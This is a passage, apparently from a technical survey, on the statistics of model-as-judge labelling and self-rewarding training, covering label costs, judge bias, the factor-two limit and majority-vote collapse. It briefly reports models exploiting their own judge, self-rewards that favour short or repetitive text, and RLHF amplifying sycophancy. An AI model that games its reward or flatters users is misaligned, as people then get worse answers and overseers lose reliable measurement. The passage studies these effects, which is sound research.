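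Reusing prompts may work for only a few rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model that judged its own answers to the same prompts in each of three rounds had win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9%. The researchers suggest that fresh prompts might prevent the decline. Consistent with this, meta-rewarding drew a new sample of prompts each round and was still improving after four, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

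The share of examples that the judge accepts can also fall, and seeded growth is very sensitive to this. If the share in the earlier example fell by 10 percentage points each round, from 50% in the first to 10% in the fifth, the final total would be about 43,000 instead of 243,000.

A falling share can mean that the judge has improved. Qi and colleagues tested their judge on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. Before training, it accepted 47 of them, of which 26 were correct. After one round, it accepted only 40, but 31 were correct, so it produced less data but more accurate data. Raising the threshold similarly makes the judge's verdicts more accurate but leaves fewer examples to train on.

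Preference pairs have a further limit because the judge has to rate one answer above the other. Suppose a judge scores four answers to each prompt, giving each answer either 4 or 5 out of 5. If it gives 5 half the time, all four answers tie on about 13% of prompts, and those prompts yield no pair. If the answers improve or the judge becomes more lenient, so that it gives 5 nine times out of ten, the share of prompts that yield no pair rises to 66%.

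Something like this happened in the meta-rewarding experiment, where two rounds of training the judge raised its average score for the same model's answers from 4.1 to over 4.7. Averaging 11 judgments breaks many of the ties, but if the answers really are equally good, the resulting preference is mostly noise.

Computing power is the final limit. Meta-rewarding needed 77 judgments for every pair of answers it kept, and more if the pair was a tie. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 tasks as Self-Instruct and trained its models on a single high-end graphics processor. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days. At that speed, a set 243 times as large would take about 13 years.

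A company with more processors could do this much faster, but its costs would still triple each time the dataset did. Self-Instruct's data cost about $600 to generate in 2022. At the same price per example, the total would reach about $146,000 after five triplings and $35 million after ten. If cheaper computing cut the price to a third, the same budget would cover only one more tripling.

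## How many human labels a model's judgments can replace

Cheap model labels save money only if replacing one human label doesn't take too many of them. In training, how many it takes depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. In measurement, there is a limit that adding more model labels can't overcome.

### Random errors are cheap to fix

Suppose people are almost evenly split over two answers, with 55% preferring answer A. A judge chooses as a randomly picked person would, but then reverses its choice at random 20% of the time. It picks A 53% of the time, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 3. Each label still varies about as much as before. The number of labels it takes to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so about 2.8 of the judge's labels, or (5/3)², do the work of one clean label. With an error rate of *e*, the lead shrinks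 by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of model labels per clean label is

1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Judge's random error rate | Model labels per clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

Lambert estimates that a human label costs roughly 100 times as much as a model label in 2026. At that ratio, a model judge whose errors are purely random saves money until its error rate reaches 45%, which is close to guessing. At Lee and colleagues' ratio of 11 to 1, it stops saving money at about 35%.

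The formula applies to pairs on which people are almost evenly split. If 95% of people prefer A and the judge has an error rate of 20%, each clean label is worth about ten of the judge's, because clean labels for such a pair hardly vary and most of the variation in the judge's labels comes from its errors. But when the preference is this strong, very few labels are enough to show which answer people prefer.

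In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers swapped the winner and loser in randomly chosen preference pairs. The reward models' accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, although their confidence drifted towards 50%. Both results fit the arithmetic, since random errors shrink each preferred response's lead without reversing it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from the noiseless experiments persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that it takes more labels to see the trend clearly when they are noisy.

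A developer who knows the judge's error rate can also undo the shrinkage, turning the judge's 53% back into 55%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) presents a training method that assumes the error rate is known, but in practice chooses the rate by testing several values on held-out data.

### Repeated errors are not

Now suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers by 55% to 45%, but the judge picks the longer one by the same margin. The majority of 100 judge labels will favour the wrong answer about 82% of the time, and the majority of 10,000 almost always will. Extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion, so no number of them can replace a clean label.

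*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about models that flatter their users. Its analysis assumes unlimited labels, which removes sampling noise, but a systematic bias in the labels still carries over to the reward model.

Real judges mostly make this kind of error, as Lee and colleagues' averaged verdicts suggested. When Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes on each synthetic pair, a single vote matched the majority an average of 91.9% of the time for helpfulness and 88.1% for summaries, so there was little noise for repeated voting to remove.

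Using many different models helps only a little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three tasks about what follows from a sentence, and compared the spread of their answers with the spread of answers from many people. Together, the models came as close to the human spread as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three tasks. Because the models share many of their errors, the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

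Adding some human labels does not reliably solve the problem either. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human examples. Llama 3.1 trained on these mixtures had a win rate of 52% to 56% on summaries, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic set. This may be partly because the two sources contained different answers, but Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, also warn that simple mixing does not generally correct a judge's bias and may reinforce it.

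They use the human labels to subtract the bias instead. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and also labels the smaller set that people have labelled. On the smaller set, the researchers calculate the training loss twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the human ones. The average difference estimates how far the judge's bias distorts the loss, and they subtract it from the loss on the large set:

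corrected loss = loss on the large set − (loss with judge's labels − loss with human labels)

If a different model wrote the answers in the human-labelled set, they give more weight to the pairs that the current generator is more likely to produce. In their experiments, this worked better than mixing and performed almost as well as training with only clean labels, although in some tests a model supplied the labels in place of people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports results competitive with fully human-labelled training while using far fewer human labels, with the largest gains over uncorrected training where the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences.

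A biased judge's labels may still be usable for training, but removing the bias requires some human labels, and those labels limit how precise the correction can be.

### Correcting a measurement

The same idea works for measurement, where statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers people would accept. A judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 1,000 answers, which people also check, the judge accepts 71% and people accept 64%. The judge is about 7 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 63%. In symbols,

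estimate = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

where s̃ is the judge's score for an answer and s is the human score. The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge scored, and the second covers the n answers that people scored too. If the developer picks those n answers at random, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

How much it varies around the right value is another matter. Its variance is

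Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The first term shrinks towards zero as the judge scores more answers, but the second depends on the number of human labels. If the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones, the second term can be so large that the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version therefore gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. With the best weight, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by

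1 / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 − ρ²) and never exceeds it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 human labels when ρ is 0.7.

| Answers scored only by the judge | Factor | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 1,320 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 1.94 | 1,940 |
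| 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 1,960 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1,960 |

Going from 10,000 model scores to a million adds the equivalent of about 160 human labels. A judge whose scores correlate more closely with human labels would help far more. At a correlation of 0.9, each human label can provide as much information as up to 5.3 labels used alone, and raising that to ten requires a correlation of about 0.95.

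Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews a study needs when it also uses a judge. If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge and ρ² is 0.7, it needs only 65 when a judge rates 2,000 answers. More judge ratings can't reduce that number below 60. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes human labels about one and a half times as valuable, and considers a judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2.

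### The factor-two theorem

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how high the correlation can be when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Developers face this situation whenever they test a new model that may be better than every existing one.

They assume each answer is either right or wrong. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let the agreement rate *a* be the share of the judge's verdicts that match the truth. They prove that if *a* is at least 50% but no higher than *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels, however many answers it scores. They also prove that no other unbiased method can produce a more precise estimate from the same randomly chosen labels than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference.

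For example, if a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, a judge that is right 90% of the time will misjudge 100 of the 1,000 answers, the same number the model got wrong. The judge's usefulness depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers it accepts | Bias | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers, catches every wrong one | 800 | −10 points | 1.80 |
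| Rejects 50 right answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 900 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 1,000 | +10 points | 1 (no gain) |

Even the most useful of these judges raises one false alarm for every real mistake it catches. If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate, adding the judge's labels would at best be as useful as having 1.98 times as many human labels.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlations on two benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with a judge's answers and calculated the highest possible factor for each combination of judge and model. The factor was often far below two, and reached two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. For MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, they compared GPT-4's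 choices between pairs of answers with those of human experts. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

They also had a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give the probability that an answer was right instead of a plain yes or no. This raised the factor for every model, but it only slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B and stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. Although these models are all old, the theorem applies equally to the newest ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

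### Why high agreement guarantees nothing

Developers often justify using a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. All three judges in the example above agree with the truth 90% of the time, yet one understates the model's score by 10 points and another overstates it by 10. Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of *r* allows a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction, and the bias can differ from one model to the next. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

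High agreement is not enough either, even without bias. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers without reading them. The judge is correct about 90% of the time, and its estimate of the model's accuracy is right on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

A judge can even reverse a ranking, placing worse models above better ones. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a second gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Scored against the judge's answers, the first model gets 95%, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and the second gets 85%, because it shares only 5. Dorner and colleagues produced the same effect on MMLU by having GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of Claude Sonnet with some mistakes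 corrected. When Llama 3 70B judged ten real leading models, the ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. This correction can change which of two results looks stronger. Banerjee and colleagues' evaluation judge agreed with a second model on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, with a kappa of 0.44. On summaries, it agreed with one of the human annotators 78% of the time, but with a higher kappa of 0.56. The likely reason is that most of the helpfulness verdicts went the same way, so the two models would often have agreed by chance.

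But a judge with a high kappa can still be unsafe to use uncorrected. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators and classed many models, including GPT-4.5 at 0.806, as "human-like" because their kappas were similar. In one of Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no judgments, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time, when the statistical test should have limited them to 5%. For judges that gave graded scores, false findings were most common when agreement was high, presumably because a consistent judge makes a small bias look statistically certain.

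Arawjo gives a simulated example in which a student adds rules to make an AI system's feedback plainer and shorter. The new version is 1.5 points better out of 25, but the model judge is biased toward longer feedback and scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. On the sample the student checks by hand, a standard measure of agreement between the judge and the student is 0.83, which looks reassuring.

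A judge's bias can also change with its instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and varied the worked examples shown to the judge. When more of the examples ended in "yes", measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark, but agreement with people did not improve. Using more "no" examples did not cause a comparable drop. A developer who edits the judge's prompt should therefore check its bias against human labels again.

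### Where the theorem stops

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to unbiased measurements of a model's performance. In training, a developer can improve the generator without knowing its exact score, and even a poor judge can help with that, as Lee and colleagues' smallest judge did.

In training, a model's judgments can therefore replace many more human labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 12,000 human comparisons of summaries, which would cost about $15,600 to collect, and the model still did worse than it did with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data. The first 230 human examples cut its win rate from 41% to about 20%, and it took about 6,000 to recover. A model judge decided these win rates, however, so the measured size of the advantage may itself need correcting.

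The limit also doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the highest possible factor is 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to twenty. Sudoku, which is easy to check, may allow such gains, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that trivia does not.

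The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Choosing which cases they label can help somewhat, but when Dorner and colleagues grouped the cases first, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for the best models. The theorem also covers any cheap labeller, including crowdworkers. If their majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are checking, even an unlimited number of crowdworkers can at most double the value of expert labels.

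Because a judge's bias can vary between the models it evaluates, a developer has to estimate it again for each one. Comparing twenty versions of a model with 1,000 human labels each takes 20,000 labels, even if the judge stays the same.

### Telling bias from quality

It would be much cheaper to remove a known bias, such as a preference for length, without any human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that a judge's comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. They take the gap between two answers' scores in the usual formula for preferences and add a term for the judge's bias:

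gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. The long answer could be better by 1 and the judge unbiased. The two answers could be equally good, and the judge's preference for length could account for the whole gap. Or the long answer could be worse by 1 and the judge's bias could be 2. All three cases predict the same verdicts. The same holds for any number of answers, because adding a fixed amount of quality per unit of length and subtracting that amount from *c* changes no prediction.

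The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every value of *c* fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Any estimate of the bias from such data therefore depends on an assumption, usually that longer answers are no better or worse on average. In their tests, the correction helped when this was roughly true and did harm when the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold that varied between 0.22 and 0.60.

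Swapping the order of the answers reveals a judge's position bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest a similar test for length, which is to compare a short and a long version of the same content. Since only length varies and quality stays the same, the comparisons show how much the judge is biased toward longer answers. This works only if the developer can rewrite the answers without changing their quality.

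Where that isn't possible, a few trusted labels can show whether the correction helps. With at least ten of them, the researchers' test never wrongly recommended the correction in 6,000 decisions, although they say their sample can only show that the true rate of such errors is at most 6%. Correcting for length made five of the cheaper judges much better at finding the best answers but didn't improve the leading models, which already showed little preference for length.

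### Assuming that the judge is not too bad

An older method corrects a judge's results by estimating how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 70% of all answers, the true share of right answers is (70 − 30)/(90 − 30), or about 67%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method's estimates vary more than those from prediction-powered inference when the developer has to estimate the two acceptance rates from a human-labelled sample. Dividing by the difference between the rates magnifies any errors in them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) still finds conditions in which a judge corrected with human labels gives a more precise result than the human labels alone.

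Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how much of a judge's value is lost because its error rates are uncertain. They consider a developer who has to show that a model fails less than 25% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of passing a model that doesn't meet the standard. Suppose people label 100 answers and a judge labels 10,000, flagging 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. If the developer knew those rates exactly, a model with a true failure rate of about 24% would have an even chance of passing. But the developer has to estimate how many failures the judge catches from the human labels, which include only about 25 failures. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a model would then need a failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance, which is only slightly less strict than the 18% needed with the human labels alone. With prediction-powered inference, it would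 need about 20%.

A developer can narrow this gap by assuming limits on the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the human-labelled cases to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then look for the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This makes the estimate vary less but can introduce some bias, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply.

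The gains are modest. The method reduced average squared error by up to about 9%, and a version with separate error-rate ranges for the judge's more and less confident judgments reduced it by up to about 30%. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more of them. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest, which is also when the ranges are least certain. If the ranges do not contain the judge's true error rates, scoring more answers with the same judge will not correct the result.

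## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own judgments

In most of the measurements above, the judge stayed the same while researchers compared it with people. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes the answers and supplies the rewards, so each update also changes the judge, and a mistake in one round can become more likely in the next.

The simplest self-reward is a majority vote among the model's own answers, which produces the pseudo-labels described earlier. Most experiments use maths problems because researchers can withhold the answer key from training and use it to measure how accurate the rewards are.

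### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times. Five of the answers are 18, two are 24 (the correct answer), and one is 30. The table compares the rewards from an answer key, a majority vote, and a softer rule that sets each answer's reward to the share of all answers that agree with it.

| Result | Answers | Answer key | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
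| 18 (wrong) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 24 (right) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

Majority voting gives seven of the eight answers the wrong reward, an average error of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for frequency rewards. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the majority is wrong, frequency rewards have a smaller error than majority voting as long as the right answer is the second most common.

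The smaller error doesn't help the right answers much. Training compares each reward with the group average, 0.47 here, so the five wrong answers of 18 are still above average and the two right answers below it. After the usual rescaling into advantages, each answer of 18 gets +0.76 under frequency rewards and +0.77 under majority voting. Each right answer gets −1.07 under frequency rewards and −1.29 under majority voting.

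Training then makes the wrong majority larger. Let *p* be the share of answers that give the most common result, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training fully optimised the current reward, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the odds of 18, the wrong majority answer, rise from 5:3 to 10:3, 20:3 and then 40:3. Over three rounds, its share rises from 63% to 93%, and the share of right answers falls from 25% to 5%. A real update makes only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% as long as the same answer stays the most common and every update makes it more common.

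If the right answer had been in the majority, its share would have risen to 100% instead, by the same arithmetic. *Co-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for questions with two possible answers. An even split is unstable, and whichever answer gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

### Why wrong majorities do little harm at first

Majority-vote training starts surprisingly well given this arithmetic. He et al. trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the answer key. Early in training, the majority-vote version did at least as well as the other on three sets of competition problems.

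*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own question. The effect of wrong labels depends instead on whether the errors from many questions push the weights in a common direction.

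Errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. Their total grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful adjustments, which do share a direction, eventually grow in proportion to it. For a large batch, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong. Errors have typical size s_e and alignment ρ_e across questions, and correct adjustments have typical size s_g and alignment ρ_g. If ρ_e is zero, the misdirection disappears no matter how many labels are wrong.

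Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The errors from majority voting were about as unaligned as those from a random reward. The majority-vote update was also about as similar to the answer-key update as two answer-key updates from different questions were to each other. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

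The researchers also corrupted correct rewards on purpose. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them left the direction of the update unchanged but shrank it by 1 − 2*e*, the same factor that shrank the random judge's lead in the previous section. Reversing the same number by a shared rule, which picked out the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed the direction. This is the same difference between noise and bias, measured during training. The result is less encouraging for model judges than for majority votes, because rewards that favour a certain kind of answer on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, fell measurably short of the answer key.

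Wilson and colleagues found that training with the answer key still gave better final results on new problems than majority voting did, and they do not conclude that voting can replace the key. Their detailed comparison of the errors covers the start of training and steps 10 and 20, long before the trouble that He and colleagues describe.

### The rise and the fall

As He and colleagues continued training, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but the rewards matched the answer key less and less often, and test accuracy fell. They varied the randomness of the answers, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty for drifting, but nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

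They compared five self-rewards, which failed in different ways.

| Self-reward | What earns more | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common result | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Answers become too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each word | Repetitive text |
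| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per word | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. As in the sharpening experiments, short answers have higher probabilities. Averaging over words removes that advantage, but a model can then raise the average by repeating words that are easy to predict.

To see whether self-rewards correct mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

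Training on a problem where the self-reward favoured a wrong answer could still help on other problems. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model's answers to two problems outside this set went from wrong to right. These were the same two it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so the self-reward already favoured their correct answers. This is good evidence that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but weak evidence that it creates knowledge.

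He and colleagues conclude that the starting model largely determines when training collapses. What matters is whether the answers it is confident about tend to be right. They propose a test called the model collapse step, the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the answer key. Under settings chosen to speed up the failure, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on all seven, so it could help a developer choose a starting model. (The researchers say it needs no true labels, although their definition compares the rewards with the key.)

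Further training before the self-rewarding stage can delay the collapse. An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a version first fine-tuned on example answers improved for a while before collapsing.

The number of problems mattered even more. Training stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but always went wrong with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved the model's results on other tests even when the majority answer to nearly every problem was wrong. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and they recommend self-rewards mainly for adapting a model to a small batch of problems it is about to solve. This is useful, but optimists about model feedback have large and growing datasets in mind.

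Some researchers regard the collapse as a fundamental limit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) instead attributes it to training that pushes too hard on the few words that state the final result. The model can then win the majority vote by changing those words without improving its reasoning. The proposed method leaves those words out of the update. It achieved results comparable to training with true labels and beat majority voting by 4.24 points when adapting models to test problems. If that holds up over much longer runs, some of the collapse is an engineering problem.

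He and colleagues also tried having the model reward itself by checking its own answers. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its expression worked. The judge's accuracy dipped around step 200 as the model started to exploit the judge, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. They class this as an external reward, though the same model did the checking. The method's success probably depends on the task, since checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The more basic version of the model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

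### Measuring the self-confirming loop

Tan and colleagues use three measures to separate the ways in which self-rewards go wrong.

The first is noise, the average distance between the reward given and the correct reward. Noise here includes any error, even a repeated one. In the eight-answer example, it is 0.88 for majority voting. The second is coupling, which is 1 minus the average distance between the reward given and the reward that the model's own answers would produce. When a model rewards itself by majority vote, those two rewards are identical, so coupling is 1, the maximum.

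The third measure, skew, shows whether the errors give too much reward or too little. It is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would produce, so a negative value means too much reward. In the example, two right answers get too little reward and five wrong ones get too much, a ratio of 0.4. Random errors would give 0.33, because there are two right answers and six wrong ones, so this question alone has almost no skew. If the model also answers a second question correctly all eight times, the vote produces no errors on it, but the two questions together have ten right answers and six wrong ones, so random errors would give a ratio of 1.67. The pooled skew is then 0.4 − 1.67, or about −1.3.

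To compare the harm done by different kinds of reward error, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They started with correct rewards and added errors of a chosen amount and type. As noise increased, the model learned more slowly and reached a lower final accuracy, until training collapsed. Errors that depended on the model's own answers reinforced the answers it already favoured, which helped when its majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. With the amount of noise held constant, these errors did more harm than independent ones, and shifting errors from over-reward to under-reward raised final accuracy.

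Rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one, because it teaches the model something false. If a reward rule misses both right answers in the example and rewards nothing, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If it rewards the five wrong answers of "18", the model learns to give that answer more often, and the mistake has a larger majority in the next round.

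A second experiment repaired the rewards during majority-vote training on the same arithmetic problems.

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped slightly more than correcting every under-reward. The two tests may have involved different numbers of corrections, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that each over-reward does more harm than each under-reward, but the experiment with a constant amount of noise also suggests that it does. This difference in harm may also explain why buying selected true labels works best when the developer discards unreliable pseudo-labels, since discarding a wrong pseudo-label removes all its over-rewards.

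### An ensemble to break the loop

Tan and colleagues' remedy replaces the single model with several copies, two by default. Each copy writes 8 answers to a question, for the same total of 16 that a single model would write, and the method takes a majority vote over all 16. The reward combines the majority-vote reward with the frequency reward, giving the vote more weight when the copies are confident. When confidence is low, the method trains on fewer of the answers that match the majority and keeps more of the others, in case one of them is right. Each copy trains on a different part of the question set, which makes the copies diverge. At the end, the method merges the copies' weights into one model.

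They tested this on a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average results on six competition-style tests, in per cent.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Frequency | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
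| Ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The ensemble did 2.2 percentage points better than the best earlier self-rewarding method (6.2% in relative terms) and 1.4 points worse than the answer key (3.6%). Accuracy roughly halved when the model judged its own answers in words, which is the closest of these methods to Self-Rewarding Language Models.

The last column shows that every self-rewarding method reduced the number of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts, while training with the answer key slightly increased it. The ensemble limited this loss but did not prevent it.

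The remaining gap was much larger on the arithmetic problems, which the researchers had created so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. The smaller Qwen model reached 71.5% with an ensemble of four copies, 60.4% with the best other self-rewarding method, and 93.2% with the answer key. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 75.8% with the ensemble, but rose to 95.5% with the key. The 3.6% figure therefore comes from one model and one set of tests, and self-rewards can trail the answer key by much more.

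The copies also remain similar to each other. They start out identical, so voting together hardly helps at first. In the main experiment, the combined vote's advantage over the average copy rose to about 5 percentage points partway through training, then fell to 2 by the end. Running two copies doubles the memory needed, though the method uses slightly less computation because it trains on fewer answers.

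### How one answer spreads to every question

The theory from He and colleagues treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why 128 problems are safe and 512 are not. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) starts from an extreme form of the collapse, in which the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

In Ding's simplified model, each question has two possible answers. The model's preference between them depends on a setting that affects only that question and a shared tendency that shifts all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number or format. With *N* questions, each separate setting receives 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared tendency receives some from every question. A larger training set therefore makes each question settle more slowly, which gives a small shared preference more time to grow.

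Questions that have already settled resist the shift. When the model votes with three answers, the vulnerable ones are those on which it gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time. The number of questions above which collapse becomes likely is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the initial random imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared tendency moves each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

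Ding simulated a model that gave its preferred answer to each question about 62% of the time, and whose preferred answer was correct on 80% of the questions. With λ set to 0.1, the threshold was about 536 questions, which is close to He and colleagues' 512 problems only because of that choice of λ. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold, but above it the model drifted to one answer for everything, so accuracy fell to 50% while the majority-vote reward approached its maximum. Multiplying the batch size by 16 only roughly doubled the threshold.

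Ding's account is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' results. Errors on different questions cancel out as long as they have no common direction, but Ding describes how a small common direction can grow until the errors no longer cancel.

Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared tendency. Collapse returned when Ding restored the tendency, and training failed more often as the tendency got stronger. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks.

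Predicting the collapse was harder. Measurements on the starting network ranked the risks fairly well but underestimated them. One version predicted to be almost safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Adding a reward for a balanced overall mix of answers stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

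If the same mechanism operates in large models, adding unlabelled questions can make self-rewarding training less stable. But the threshold may not apply to every method, since Tan and colleagues' ensemble improved smoothly as its training set grew from 8,000 to about a million questions.

### Over-optimising a judge that stays fixed

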